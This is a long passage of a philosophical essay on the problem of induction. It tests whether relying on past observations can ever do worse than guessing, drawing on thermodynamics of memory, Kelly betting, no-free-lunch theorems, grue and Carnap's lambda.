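Someone who always calls heads doesn't need to watch the coin, but someone who predicts from past tosses has to observe them, remember them and work out what they imply. If the tosses are independent, this effort doesn't improve their predictions.

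Physicists have worked out a minimum price for one part of it, the memory. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, consider any system that responds to a changing signal, such as a molecule in a cell. Each time the signal changes, it does work on the system. The system then adjusts to the new signal while exchanging heat with its surroundings. Its state now carries some information about the current signal, which is its memory, and some information about the *next* signal, which is its predictive information. The energy that the system wastes on average when the signal next changes is

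*k*T × (memory − predictive information),

where T is the temperature, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and one bit of information counts as 0.69. Still and colleagues call the difference in brackets "useless nostalgia".

The proof is short. The wasted energy is the work done on the system minus the increase in its free energy, which is the part of its energy still available to do work. Free energy has one term for the system's average energy and another for the uncertainty about its state. The work equals the change in average energy, so those two terms cancel. This leaves the increase in uncertainty about the system's state for someone who knows the new signal instead of the old one, which equals the memory minus the predictive information. The result holds for any random signal that the system doesn't influence, including one whose past carries no information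 about its future.

Suppose a small device keeps an almost perfect copy of the last toss. If the coin is fair, the device's memory holds 1 bit, none of it predictive, so it wastes at least 0.69 *k*T a toss, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. If *r* is 0.8, only 0.278 bits are predictive, and the device still wastes energy on the other 0.722. A device that remembers nothing has no nostalgia and avoids this waste in both cases. *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019) draws the lesson that an efficient system forgets whatever doesn't help predict its surroundings. In an independent world, such a system would remember nothing.

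This waste can be significant for a molecular machine but hardly matters to a person. Still and colleagues note that many molecular machines run on ATP, the cell's fuel, and that each ATP molecule releases about 20 *k*T. Storing a useless bit wastes about a thirtieth of that energy. For a person, the hour spent watching tosses is a far greater loss.

Acting on a wrong prediction can also waste energy. In *Thermodynamic Overfitting and Generalization*, Boyd, Crutchfield and colleagues (2024) study machines that turn heat into useful work by exploiting patterns in a sequence of symbols. To do this efficiently, a machine needs a built-in model of the sequence. By their formula, a machine built for a coin with *r* = 0.8 yields 0.193 *k*T of work a toss on that coin, but consumes 0.223 *k*T a toss on a fair coin. These are Kelly's 0.278-bit gain and 0.322-bit loss in units of energy. Boyd and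 colleagues prove that the energy a machine with the wrong model wastes is again a relative entropy.

They also show that a machine can learn too much from a short record. For each sequence of up to a hundred symbols, they chose the machines with one, two and three memory states that would have produced the most work from it. Machines with more memory always did at least as well on the sequence used to choose them. But with fewer than about fifty symbols to learn from, the three-state machine would lose an unlimited amount of energy on new symbols from the same source, because at least one of its memory states had never received one of the symbols and so gave it a probability of zero.

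A gambler who uses the straight rule to bet on repeats runs the same risk. After one repeat, the observed frequency of repeats is 100%, so the gambler stakes everything on another. If the coin is fair, they have an even chance of going broke on that bet. Boyd and colleagues avoid the problem by adding a penalty for setting up the machine's probabilities. In the simplest version, the best probabilities then follow Laplace's rule, which never gives any outcome a probability of zero.

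Predictive memory is not always worth the energy it uses either. *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (2025) considers agents whose actions affect their surroundings, so that predicting what comes next can require remembering past actions. In some environments, an agent that makes the best use of energy has to forget some of those actions, so it can't predict as well as possible.

Weak dominance fails if keeping a record takes any effort at all, so a defender can't reply that the effort is often too small to matter. The defender can instead weigh the effort against the possible gain. If the effort is equivalent to losing 0.001 points a toss, and following the record would gain 0.3 points a toss when *r* is 0.8, the record is worth keeping for anyone who gives that coin a probability above 1 in 300. Most people would probably accept this argument, but it relies on probabilities, so someone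 who refuses to assign any can ignore it.

### A lawless world

The best reply is that these losses matter only if people could have made good use of what they saved. In a world where the past carries no information about the future, a gambler who refuses to bet keeps their money, but they can't use their experience of shops to predict whether money will buy bread tomorrow, or whether the bread will nourish them. Someone who doesn't keep a record saves an hour but has no reliable way to use it well. If every other method fails there too, as Salmon holds on Reichenbach's behalf, a person who relies on the past gives up nothing they could have counted on.

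This reply also answers the objection that the bet uses energy. The results of Still and colleagues depend on heat and work continuing to behave as they have so far, and we couldn't count on that in a lawless world.

The reply doesn't restore weak dominance. In some lawless histories, a gambler who saved his money happens to be able to buy bread with it the next day, while a gambler who lost his goes hungry. As with bread and gravel, we can show only that the two gamblers do equally well on average, using the principle of indifference.

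The reply also assumes that regularities have broken down by the time a person would use what they saved. If a farmer eats less in winter to keep grain for sowing, and the seasons stop following any pattern in spring, the seed is wasted. The farmer has gone hungry for months while food still nourished people, so relying on the past left the farmer worse off.

### A roulette table in an orderly world

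The reply is weakest for a world that is orderly in general but random in one domain. A roulette wheel with a single zero has 37 pockets, 18 red and 18 black, and a winning bet on a colour returns twice the stake. If the wheel is fair, each unit bet on red returns an average of 2 × 18/37 = 36/37, whatever happened on earlier spins. The casino therefore keeps about 2.7% of the money bet on colours, and players can't change this by studying earlier spins.

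Suppose one player sees a run of red and becomes 80% confident that the next spin will also be red. Under Kelly's rule, they stake 60% of their money. If they keep betting this way and win five bets out of ten, they have 11% of their money left, just like the gambler with the fair coin. A second player thinks past spins are irrelevant and keeps their money. Outside the casino, money still buys bread and bread still nourishes, so the first player has lost something of value. They have also lost time, because they could have spent the hours studying old spins on weather forecasts or train timetables, where the past does help.

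A defender can object that the first player is bad at induction. People have recorded roulette results for a long time, and casinos have made steady profits from players with systems. A person who relied on *all* their past experience would conclude that earlier spins don't help predict later ones. This answer works in an orderly world, where experience can show us which parts of the world are random, and someone who has learned this has no reason to bet on red. But the third premise was supposed to hold for someone who doesn't yet know which kind of world, or wheel, they are facing.

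Finding out would take that person time. A worn wheel might favour some pockets. A bet on a single number returns 36 times the stake, so a pocket that came up one time in 30 would be very profitable. But a fair pocket comes up one time in 37, and the person would need to record a few thousand spins to tell the two apart with any confidence. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely they think it is that the wheel is worn, how much they could win and what else they could do with the time.

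Reichenbach required only that *some* series of events have limiting frequencies, so he could accept that particular domains are unpredictable. The no-downside argument is likewise more convincing about the world as a whole than about any one part of it. If the whole world became lawless, a person who relied on the past would lose nothing they could have counted on, at least from then on. That is a reason to use the past somewhere rather than nowhere, but it gives a roulette player no reason to predict the next spin from the last ten.

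## Can relying on the past do worse than guessing?

A roulette player who bets based on earlier spins loses money because the spins have no pattern. A person can lose much faster when there is a pattern but it is the opposite of the one they expect.

The repeating coin with *r* = 0.2 satisfies the redundancy assumption as well as the coin with *r* = 0.8 does, since adjacent tosses share 0.278 bits in both cases. But it switches four times in five, so someone who always predicts that the last result will repeat is right only 20% of the time and would do better by guessing.

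The gambler who puts 80% of their wealth on a repeat and 20% on a switch does very badly. A repeat still multiplies their wealth by 1.6 and a switch by 0.4, but switches are now four times as common, so the growth rate is

0.2 × log₂ 1.6 + 0.8 × log₂ 0.4 = 0.136 − 1.058 = −0.922 bits a round.

This is a loss of about 47% a round, and ten rounds with two repeats leave the gambler with less than a five-hundredth of their money. In Kelly's formula, the coin offers 0.278 bits a round, but the penalty D for the gambler's inaccurate probabilities is 1.2 bits. False confidence about a fair coin left the number of correct calls and the average wealth unchanged, but here the average wealth also falls, by 36% a round. The average squared penalty is 0.52, about twice what a constant forecast of one half would get.

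Such a pattern is ordinary. Suppose you shuffle two red cards and two black ones and turn them over one at a time. If the first is red, only one of the remaining three is red, so the second card matches the first in color with probability 1/3. The first card carries 0.082 bits of information about the second. The first toss of a coin carries the same amount about the second toss if, as Laplace assumed, all biases are equally likely beforehand, but the two tosses match with probability 2/3. In an anti-inductive world, patterns generally behave like the cards, so the past is informative but expecting more of the same does worse than guessing.

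### A third column

The two-column table put every informative world under one heading and filled in the results from a coin that suited the rule. Separating the two kinds of informative coin gives a different picture:

| | Patterns continue (*r* = 0.8) | No information (*r* = 0.5) | Patterns reverse (*r* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the last result again | Right 80% of the time | Right 50% of the time | Right 20% of the time |
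| Always call heads | Right 50% of the time | Right 50% of the time | Right 50% of the time |
| Call the opposite of the last result | Right 20% of the time | Right 50% of the time | Right 80% of the time |

Calling the last result again does better than always calling heads in one column and worse in another, so neither option weakly dominates the other. Under minimax, the rule that Shaffer combined with dominance, ignoring the record is now the better choice because its worst result is 50%, while the worst result of following the record is 20%.

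A person could still choose by assigning probability *p* to the coin that tends to repeat and *q* to the coin that tends to switch. Their chance of a correct call when they follow the last result is then 0.5 + 0.3(*p* − *q*). With two columns, following the last result beat guessing for any *p* above zero, but with three it does so only if they think repetition more likely than reversal. By Hume's argument, neither logic nor experience can justify that belief without circularity. Deleting the third column would restore the case for following the past, but the only ground for deleting it is a version of the uniformity principle, which that case was supposed to do without.

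### Pascal's missing gods

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should bet on God's existence because reason can't settle whether God exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* presents the simplest version of his argument as a table:

| | There is a God | There is no God |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on God | Wins everything | Nothing changes |
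| Bet against God | Ends in misery | Nothing changes |

The worst outcome of betting on God is as good as the best outcome of betting against him, and in one column betting on God is better. The two-column coin table has the same structure, since the worst result of following the last toss equals the best result of always calling heads.

The best-known objection to Pascal is that his table leaves out the possibility that a rival religion is true. Denis Diderot remarked in 1746 that an imam could reason in the same way, and J. L. Mackie added that Mormons and worshippers of Odin, among others, might have the only route to salvation. If some other god punishes people who bet on Pascal's God, that bet is no longer free of risk.

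A counter-inductive reasoner could copy Diderot's imam and argue that either patterns tend to reverse or the past carries no information. In the first case counter-induction beats guessing, and in the second it does no worse. This argument is as good as the original one for relying on the past, and it has the same fault, because it leaves out the coin with *r* = 0.8.

Some of Pascal's defenders answer that the rival gods are less probable. Jeff Jordan would dismiss outlandish ones because they have "no backing of tradition", while William Lycan and George Schlesinger prefer a perfect God as the simplest hypothesis. Neither answer helps much against anti-inductive worlds. The inductive counterpart of tradition is the record of patterns that have continued so far, and relying on that record to justify induction is circular. Simplicity doesn't help either, because a coin that tends to switch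 takes no more words to describe than one that tends to repeat.

### Counting the worlds

The no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results from machine learning, suggest that unfavourable worlds are not rare. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) shows, in loose terms, that for any two methods of learning from data, the first makes fewer errors on new cases in "as many" situations as the second does.

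Three coin tosses are enough to see why. For each of the eight possible sequences, the table gives the number of correct calls, out of two, that each of three methods makes on the second and third tosses.

| Sequence | Call the last result again | Call the opposite | Always call heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| HHT | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HTH | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| HTT | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 2 |
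| THT | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| TTH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TTT | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Predicting that the last result will repeat is right twice on two sequences, once on four and never on two. The other two methods have the same spread of scores, but on different sequences. All three average one correct prediction out of two, as guessing would.

No method can improve on this average. In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) imagine someone who predicts each morning whether breakfast will be tasty, using only the record of earlier mornings. For three mornings, including a blind guess on the first, there are 128 possible methods. Across the eight possible histories, each method is right three times in one, twice in three, once in three, and never in one.

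The same reasoning works when the cases have no order in time. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider an unknown rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. Someone has seen it turn 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and wants to know what it does to 0. About 288 quintillion rules fit these three observations, and they split evenly among the 19 possible answers for 0. Counting the rules therefore doesn't support the guess most people would make, that the rule leaves every number unchanged.

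Comparing the track records of methods does not help either. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) describes two professors, Smith and Jones, who design competing search methods. Smith's have done better on most problems so far. One rule predicts that Smith will stay ahead, and another predicts a "magical flipping" after which Jones will be ahead. By Wolpert's count, each rule beats the other in the same number of universes. Salmon's counter-inductive reasoner, who expected a record of failure to turn into success, would therefore do better in as many possible worlds as the inductive reasoner would.

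These ties depend on how forecasts are scored. With the squared penalty, a constant forecast of one half does better, on average over all sequences, than a forecast that expects repeats, as it did with the fair coin.

### Should every sequence count equally?

To turn a count of sequences into an expected score, we have to give each sequence a probability, and the theorems give them all the same one. This even prior rules out learning from the start, so it is hardly surprising that all methods do equally well under it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote Rao and colleagues (1995), who wrote that it defines "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

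Extending the even prior to infinite sequences shows how much confidence it involves. Gerhard Schurz points out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) that someone who does so is certain in advance that heads will come up half the time in the long run and that no computer program could generate the sequence. In other words, they are certain that no method can do better than guessing over the long run.

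Other weightings break the tie. Laplace's prior gives HHH and TTT a probability of 1/4 each and the other six sequences 1/12 each. Predicting that the last result will repeat then averages 1.33 correct predictions out of 2, and predicting the opposite averages 0.67.

Wolpert says that he uses the even weighting as a tool and does not recommend it as a belief. He argues that an uneven weighting helps induction only if it is uneven in the right direction. Suppose we take Laplace's prior and turn over the second toss in every sequence. HTH and THT now have a probability of 1/4 each, the other six sequences have 1/12 each, and calling the opposite averages 1.33. Every prior that favours repetition has a counterpart that favours alternation in this way, and Wolpert proves that the methods again do equally well when averaged evenly over all priors.

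Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this doesn't solve the problem, because weighting priors evenly needs a justification as much as weighting sequences evenly does. They hold that Wolpert has to supply that justification, and that people can use a method without first refuting the claim that all methods are equivalent. They also doubt that it makes sense to speak of the objective chance of a whole learning situation.

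Rathmanner and Hutter object that the theorems make general learning futile, which contradicts our experience. Our experience does suggest that the world has more repetition than the even prior allows, and Wolpert agrees that this is why some methods work better in practice. Someone who doubts induction can accept this and still ask why the repetition should continue. Wolpert's criticism from the opposite side has the same difficulty. Wolpert (2023), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, says that thousands of experiments in statistical physics contradict a prior like Laplace's, which he takes Schurz to favour. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, denies favouring it. Whether or not he does, experiments can't show which prior someone should hold before they have any experience.

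Sterkenburg and Grünwald are right that the theorems don't show that induction is no better than guessing. But this does little to help the no-downside argument, because the claim that induction is *never* worse than guessing is much stronger than the claim that it is better on average. A single possible world where induction does worse is enough to refute the stronger claim, however improbable that world is.

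Sterkenburg and Grünwald also state a weaker theorem that needs no weighting. For any method that works from the data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other method does well. They report that Gordon Belot has proved versions of this for prediction, in which every method has an "evil twin" that never does well in the same situations. Schurz concludes that no single rule for predicting events can succeed wherever any method could, as Reichenbach hoped induction would.

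### White's apprentice demons

In *The Problem of the Problem of Induction* (2015), the philosopher Roger White accepts the even weighting and tries to use it to find a reason, independent of experience, for thinking induction reliable. In Barnett and Li's reconstruction of the argument in *Fool Me Once*, White asks us to imagine that we are apprentice demons who must design a sequence of 0s and 1s that will frustrate an inductive reasoner.

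It is surprisingly hard for a demon to devise a sequence on which induction does worse than guessing. The demon has to build up a pattern and then break it, over and over. A sequence of only 0s won't work, nor will 0101 repeated, because the reasoner will predict them perfectly. A sequence with no pattern won't work either, since a sensible reasoner who sees no pattern makes no prediction and so no mistakes. And if the demon breaks the pattern at regular intervals, as in 00001111 repeated, the reasoner will eventually notice that too. So there seem to be many sequences on which induction does well, many on which it makes no prediction, and very few on which it does badly. If all sequences are equally probable, induction is more likely to succeed than to fail.

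Barnett and Li show that this conclusion is false. They give a method one point for a correct prediction, minus one for a wrong prediction, and zero for no prediction. Suppose a reasoner has seen the first *k* digits and predicts that the next is 1. Of the complete sequences that begin with those digits, exactly half continue with 1 and half with 0. If all sequences are equally probable, the prediction's expected score is zero. The same is true of every other prediction, so the expected total is also zero. If White were right, induction would make money on a fair roulette wheel with no zero, where every sequence of red and black is also equally probable.

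They also explain why White's argument is so tempting. Induction is "shy", meaning it stops making predictions after a few failures. To show that shyness has nothing to do with reliability, they invent a rule called Fool Me Once, which predicts 0 until the first 1 appears and then makes no more predictions. It can't fail more than once on any sequence, and it scores highly on a long run of 0s. They also consider a simple inductive rule that predicts whichever digit has been more common so far and makes no prediction when the two are tied. The table shows how many of the 32 five-digit sequences give each rule a particular score.

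| Score | Fool Me Once | Predict the more common digit |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | 1 | 0 |
| +4 | 0 | 2 |
| +3 | 1 | 0 |
| +2 | 2 | 6 |
| +1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 8 | 4 |
| −1 | 16 | 8 |
| −2 | 0 | 8 |

White was right that induction can succeed spectacularly but can't fail spectacularly. The inductive rule scores +4 on two sequences and never scores below −2. But it loses points on sixteen sequences and gains them on only twelve. The losses are smaller on average, and in total they exactly cancel the gains.

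Schurz adds that White writes as if one inductive method could recognise whatever pattern a sequence has. But different inductive rules often contradict each other, so a reasoner needs a way to choose between them, and the theorem applies to any rule for choosing too. Schurz leaves open whether more sequences suit at least one rule in an inductive family than suit at least one of those rules' counter-inductive opposites. He points out that it would not help much if they did, because no single method could succeed on all those sequences.

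One could try to save White's conclusion by assigning equal probability to every frequency instead of every sequence, which leads back to Laplace's prior. But Schurz sees no objective answer to which assignment is more natural.

### Noticing the reversals

Someone who keeps predicting that a coin will repeat its last result, when it keeps switching between heads and tails, seems to be ignoring the evidence. Unlike Pascal's gambler, they see how each bet turns out and can change their method.

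The gambler who estimates the chance of a repeat by Laplace's rule does this. If twenty of the first hundred tosses are repeats, they learn to bet on switches and turn 1 unit into 23 million, just as they would with eighty repeats. Someone who only makes calls can do the same by counting repeats and switches and predicting whichever has been more common. In the long run they will be right about 80% of the time if *r* is 0.8 or 0.2, and half the time if it is 0.5. In all three columns, this learner is right at least as often in the long run as someone who always calls heads, so judged by correct calls alone, weak dominance returns for these three coins.

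The reply therefore succeeds against the coin with *r* = 0.2, but it defends learning from the record, which is different from expecting more of the same. A person who has eaten nourishing bread every day wants a reason to expect the next loaf to nourish them. Someone who thinks long runs are likely to end also relies on the record, but grows more worried about the next loaf after each good one.

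The learner who counts switches is also projecting a pattern. They assume that a coin that has mostly switched will keep switching, and that assumption can fail in the same way. Schurz describes a series of rules and the sequences that defeat them. A rule that predicts the more common side, and heads when the two are level, gets every toss of THTHTH… wrong. A rule that divides the tosses into pairs and predicts the most common pair can recognise the alternation, but with Schurz's way of breaking ties it gets every toss of HTTHHTTH… wrong. So does the learner who counts repeats and switches, if they predict a repeat when the counts are level. A rule that counts blocks of four can recognise this sequence, but a pattern eight tosses long defeats it. All these sequences are perfectly regular, so the past is fully informative about the future for anyone who knows the pattern.

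Any fixed rule that must predict heads or tails on each toss will be wrong every time on some sequence of tosses. A forecaster can always avoid this risk by giving heads a probability of one half on every toss, and some learning rules limit the possible losses more cleverly.

Seeing a reversal is also not enough to learn from it. Someone with the even prior can watch a coin switch eighty times in a hundred and still think a switch is no more likely than a repeat. Ebtekar and colleagues make the same point about evolution. They imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed rule that assigns each number from 0 to 18 a number in the same range. Each day the creatures are given a number, and only those whose rule leaves it unchanged survive. After 4, 8 and 11, every survivor gets those three numbers right. But if the original population contained all possible rules in equal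 proportions, only one survivor in nineteen gets a new number right on the fourth day, which is no better than chance.

Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that the starting population in nature would have been less even, because molecules form simple computing machines more readily than complicated ones. Simple rules would then have been common from the start, and selection could favour creatures that generalised well. This plausibly explains how learners evolved to notice when a coin keeps switching. But it can't reassure someone who doubts induction, because what we know about molecules comes from experience.

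## Which pattern should be carried into the future?

Someone who accepts the bet has decided to let the past guide their predictions but doesn't have a prediction yet. Suppose they have examined a hundred emeralds, and all were green. The assumption that past and future share information allows them to expect the next emerald to be either green or blue. They need another reason to project one pattern rather than the other.

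### Rules that agree only in the end

Reichenbach met a version of this difficulty. In *Probability and Induction*, a chapter of *Experience and Prediction*, he points out that instead of the observed frequency, *f*ₙ, which the straight rule uses, one could estimate

*f*ₙ + *c*ₙ,

where *c*ₙ is a correction that shrinks to zero as the number of cases grows. If the frequency has a limit, every rule of this kind finds it. Laplace's rule is one of them, and so is the rule that puts the death rate from death caps at zero until a million people have eaten them. Whatever number between 0 and 1 a person would like to use today, some convergent rule gives it, so the convergence proof supports no particular estimate at any point that people will reach.

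Reichenbach's first answer is that the straight rule carries the smallest risk because an arbitrary correction may delay convergence. He admitted that a correction may also speed up convergence, as a good clairvoyant's would. If nobody knows which will happen, the possible delay is a weak reason for making no correction.

The claim is also false on one natural reading of "risk". After a single coin toss, the straight rule estimates the chance of heads as 1 if the coin landed heads and 0 if it landed tails, so if the coin is fair, the average squared error is 0.25. Someone who instead estimates 3/4 after heads and 1/4 after tails has an average squared error of 0.0625, whatever the chance of heads. This extends to *n* tosses by adding ½√*n* imaginary heads and as many imaginary tails to the record. The resulting rule converges, and its worst average squared error is always smaller than the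 straight rule's. This calculation assumes that the tosses are independent, which Reichenbach could not take for granted, but without some such assumption it is hard to see what "smallest risk" means.

By 1949 Reichenbach had a second answer, that the rules give equivalent descriptions and we may pick the simplest, much as we may choose between metres and feet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him objects that the rules are equivalent only in the limit. Before that, they can give conflicting estimates of the same danger. For example, one rule may put the death rate from a mushroom at 80% and another at 1%.

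### Salmon's two conditions

Salmon looked for a better reason to exclude the other rules. In *On Vindicating Induction* (1963), he imposed normalizing conditions, which require that the estimates for a complete set of mutually exclusive outcomes are never negative and add up to 1. He also imposed linguistic invariance, which requires that an estimate stays the same when someone describes the same evidence in different words.

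A rule that adds 0.01 to every frequency breaks the first condition. Laplace's rule satisfies the first but breaks the second. After one draw, which produces a white ball, it gives white 2/3 if the categories are "white" and "not white". If we split "not white" into "black" and "red" and treat the three colours alike, the corresponding rule gives white (1 + 1)/(1 + 3) = 1/2. The straight rule gives 1 either way.

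Together, the conditions come close to singling out the straight rule. Let *g*(*k*) be the estimate for a colour that has come up *k* times in *N* draws, and assume that this estimate depends only on *k* and *N*. If we merge two colours that have come up *k* and *m* times, the estimates for the remaining colours don't change, and the total must still be 1. So *g*(*k* + *m*) = *g*(*k*) + *g*(*m*). A colour that has come up *k* times therefore gets *k* times the estimate of a colour that has come up once. Since a colour that has come up every time must get 1, *g*(*k*) = *k*/*N*.

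The weak point is the assumption that only the count affects the estimate. Consider a rule that uses only the frequency in the most recent half of the record. Its estimates add up to 1, don't depend on vocabulary, and converge to the limit if there is one. Yet after fifty red balls followed by fifty white ones, this rule puts the long-run frequency of white at 1, while the straight rule puts it at 1/2. To exclude this rule, Salmon would need a reason to weigh old and new evidence equally, and whether there is one depends on how stable the world is.

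Salmon also conceded that the straight rule itself leads to contradictions unless we restrict the predicates it applies to. Nearly thirty years later, he wrote that his conditions had brought important progress but "did not do the whole job".

### Green and grue

The contradictions come from "grue", a word invented by the American philosopher Nelson Goodman. In his definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) quotes, something examined before a future time *t* is grue if it is green, and anything else is grue if it is blue. If *t* falls just after we examine the hundredth emerald, and all hundred have been green, then all hundred have also been grue. The straight rule leads us to expect green emeralds from now on if we apply it to "green", but blue ones if we apply it to "grue". The second prediction can come true without any emerald changing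 colour.

Although the definition of "grue" mentions a time, this doesn't show that the word is defective, because whether a definition mentions a time depends on which words we start with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which applies to blue things examined before *t* and otherwise to green ones, would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen". Goodman's solution was to prefer "green" because people have used it in many more past predictions. This describes our habits well, but a word's history is also evidence from the past, and we would need a reason to rely on it.

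Knowing exactly how much information the past carries about the future isn't enough to determine which pattern to expect. Suppose we start with Laplace's prior for the colours of emeralds, then swap green and blue for every emerald after the hundredth in every possible history. After a hundred green emeralds, the original prior gives the next one a probability of 101/102 of being green, while the altered prior gives it the same probability of being blue. Yet the mutual information is the same under both priors, because swapping the labels doesn't change how much the first hundred emeralds reduce uncertainty about the rest.

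Examining more emeralds before *t* does not help either. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, following Karl Popper. If two hypotheses both imply the evidence, Bayes's theorem multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Someone who first thinks "all emeralds are green" is twice as likely as "all emeralds are grue" will still think so at *t*, however many emeralds they have seen. Popper called this result "shattering". Martin and colleagues adapt his example to an observer who watches swans only in the city of Raleigh and wants to know whether swans are white everywhere, or white in Raleigh and black everywhere else.

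The same point came up in a discussion of the forum post *Justifying Induction*, which argues that tomorrow's sunrise must raise the probability that the sun will rise every day for the next 10,000 days. A commenter replied that it also raises the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow and never again. The author answered that a sunrise the day after would refute the second hypothesis. That is true, but there is always another hypothesis that puts the last sunrise one day later.

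Martin and colleagues propose replacing probabilities with degrees of possibility, so that compatibility with the evidence isn't enough to justify believing a hypothesis. This may protect people from overconfidence, but it gives them no reason to prefer green to grue when both fit the evidence equally well.

### When order doesn't matter

One assumption that does lead to "more of the same" is that the order of the observations is irrelevant. A person's probabilities for a series of coin tosses are exchangeable if all records with the same number of heads and tails are equally probable. HHT, for example, must be as probable as HTH and THH. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that if this holds for an unlimited sequence, the person's probabilities match those of someone who thinks the tosses are independent and the coin has a fixed but possibly unknown chance of landing heads,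 even if the person doesn't believe there is any such chance.

If the chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, the first toss has a probability of 0.5 of landing heads, and the probability of two heads is the average of 0.4² and 0.6², which is 0.26. After one head, the probability of another is 0.26 ÷ 0.5 = 0.52. The probability rises because the average of the squares is greater than the square of the average, which is true for any spread of possible chances. The tosses can therefore never be negatively correlated. A run of heads always makes another head more probable than it was at the start, unless the person is certain of the chance beforehand. In that case, the tosses are independent and the person learns nothing from them.

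Together, exchangeability and the redundancy assumption support expecting more of what we have already seen. If the order of tosses in an unlimited sequence is irrelevant, and past tosses carry any information about the next, then seeing heads is a reason to expect heads.

The sequence does have to be unlimited. A commenter on *Justifying Induction* describes an urn that holds five white balls and five red ones. If someone draws without putting the balls back, every order is equally probable, but drawing a white ball first lowers the probability that the second is white from 1/2 to 4/9. The correlation between the two draws is −1/9. With *n* exchangeable observations, the correlation can be as low as −1/(*n* − 1) but no lower, because the total number of white balls would then have a negative variance, which is impossible. This bound approaches zero as *n* grows, so the correlation cannot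 be negative in an unlimited sequence.

The effect of the first white ball depends on what the person believes about how the urn was filled:

| Belief about the ten balls | Probability of a second white ball after a first |
|---|---|
| Exactly five are white | 4/9 |
| A fair coin decided the colour of each ball | 1/2 |
| Every number of white balls from 0 to 10 is equally likely | 2/3 |

The commenter, following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, suggests that induction works when we know nothing about the urn and adopt the prior with the greatest entropy. But among priors for the possible histories of draws, the even prior has the greatest entropy, and it corresponds to the second row, where nobody learns anything. To reach the third row, a person has to spread their uncertainty evenly over the *number* of white balls instead.

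Exchangeability also excludes patterns that depend on order. The repeating coin with *r* = 0.8 produces HHT with probability 0.08 and HTH with probability 0.02, so someone who treats order as irrelevant will miss what makes that coin predictable. They can capture the pattern by treating the order of repeats and switches as irrelevant instead, but then they have to decide which events to count.

Grue raises the same question. Suppose *t* falls between the second emerald and the third, and a person uses Laplace's prior for green and blue. Three green emeralds, which are grue, grue and bleen in that order, have a probability of 1/4. Reordering the record to bleen, grue, grue describes a blue emerald, a green one and a blue one, which has a probability of only 1/12. The probability therefore depends on the order of grue and bleen, though not on the order of green and blue. Exchangeability is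 thus a uniformity principle for whichever predicates are chosen, which leaves the original problem of how to choose them.

### The speed of learning

Someone who has chosen the predicates and treats order as irrelevant still has to decide how quickly to learn. Carnap's later work covers the options with a single number, λ (lambda). For two colours, after *n* white balls in *N* draws, the probability of white on the next draw is

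(*n* + λ/2) ÷ (*N* + λ).

It is as if the person had already seen λ draws, half of them white. The larger λ is, the more evidence they need to change their expectations by a given amount.

| λ | 1 white in 1 draw | 10 white in 10 | 90 white in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (straight rule) | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 (Laplace's rule) | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
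| Infinite (even prior) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Setting λ to −10 even gives the right answers for the urn with five balls of each colour, until the urn is empty.

Every finite λ from zero upwards gives a convergent rule, so Reichenbach's argument gives no reason to prefer one over another. The best value depends on the coin. If each toss independently lands heads 90% of the time, the λ with the smallest average squared error is about 0.6. For a 70% chance it is 5.25, and for a fair coin it is infinite. Picking the best λ therefore requires knowing how biased the coin is, which is what the formula is being used to find out.

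The logician John Venn also disliked Laplace's choice because it left open what counts as a repetition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, W. S. Jevons had used the rule to give odds of 2 to 1 that, if the first shark someone sees is accompanied by a pilot fish, the next will be too. Venn asked whether the pilot fish had to swim in front, at the same distance, and in the same ocean and season. Nobody can fill in *n* without answering such questions, which Venn raised long before Goodman invented grue.

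Chloé de Canson's thesis *Beliefs About the Unobserved* (2020) argues that justifying a prior is the same problem as justifying later probabilities, though Bayesians often treat it as a separate one when they say that everything depends on the prior. Given a rule for updating on evidence, a justification of someone's probabilities at one time would justify them at every other time, so going back to a time before any evidence makes the task no easier. The thesis accepts the sceptical consequence that, if we judge probabilities by the means people have of finding out, none about the unobserved is better justified than any other.

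### Choosing the simpler pattern

Many people would choose green because it is simpler. *Dissolving the Problem of Induction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further, claiming that Hume's problem reduces to the problem of justifying Occam's razor, the preference for simpler theories. It draws on the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that scientists don't extrapolate from repeated observations but look for theories that explain them. A theory that covers both past and future is more compact than one that treats them separately. The essay concludes that if we are justified in preferring compact theories, we need no further justification for expecting the future to resemble the past.

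This removes the vague notion of resemblance, but may not make the problem easier. One reader objected that resemblance between past and future is only one of many ways for a theory to be simple, so defending simplicity in general requires proving more.

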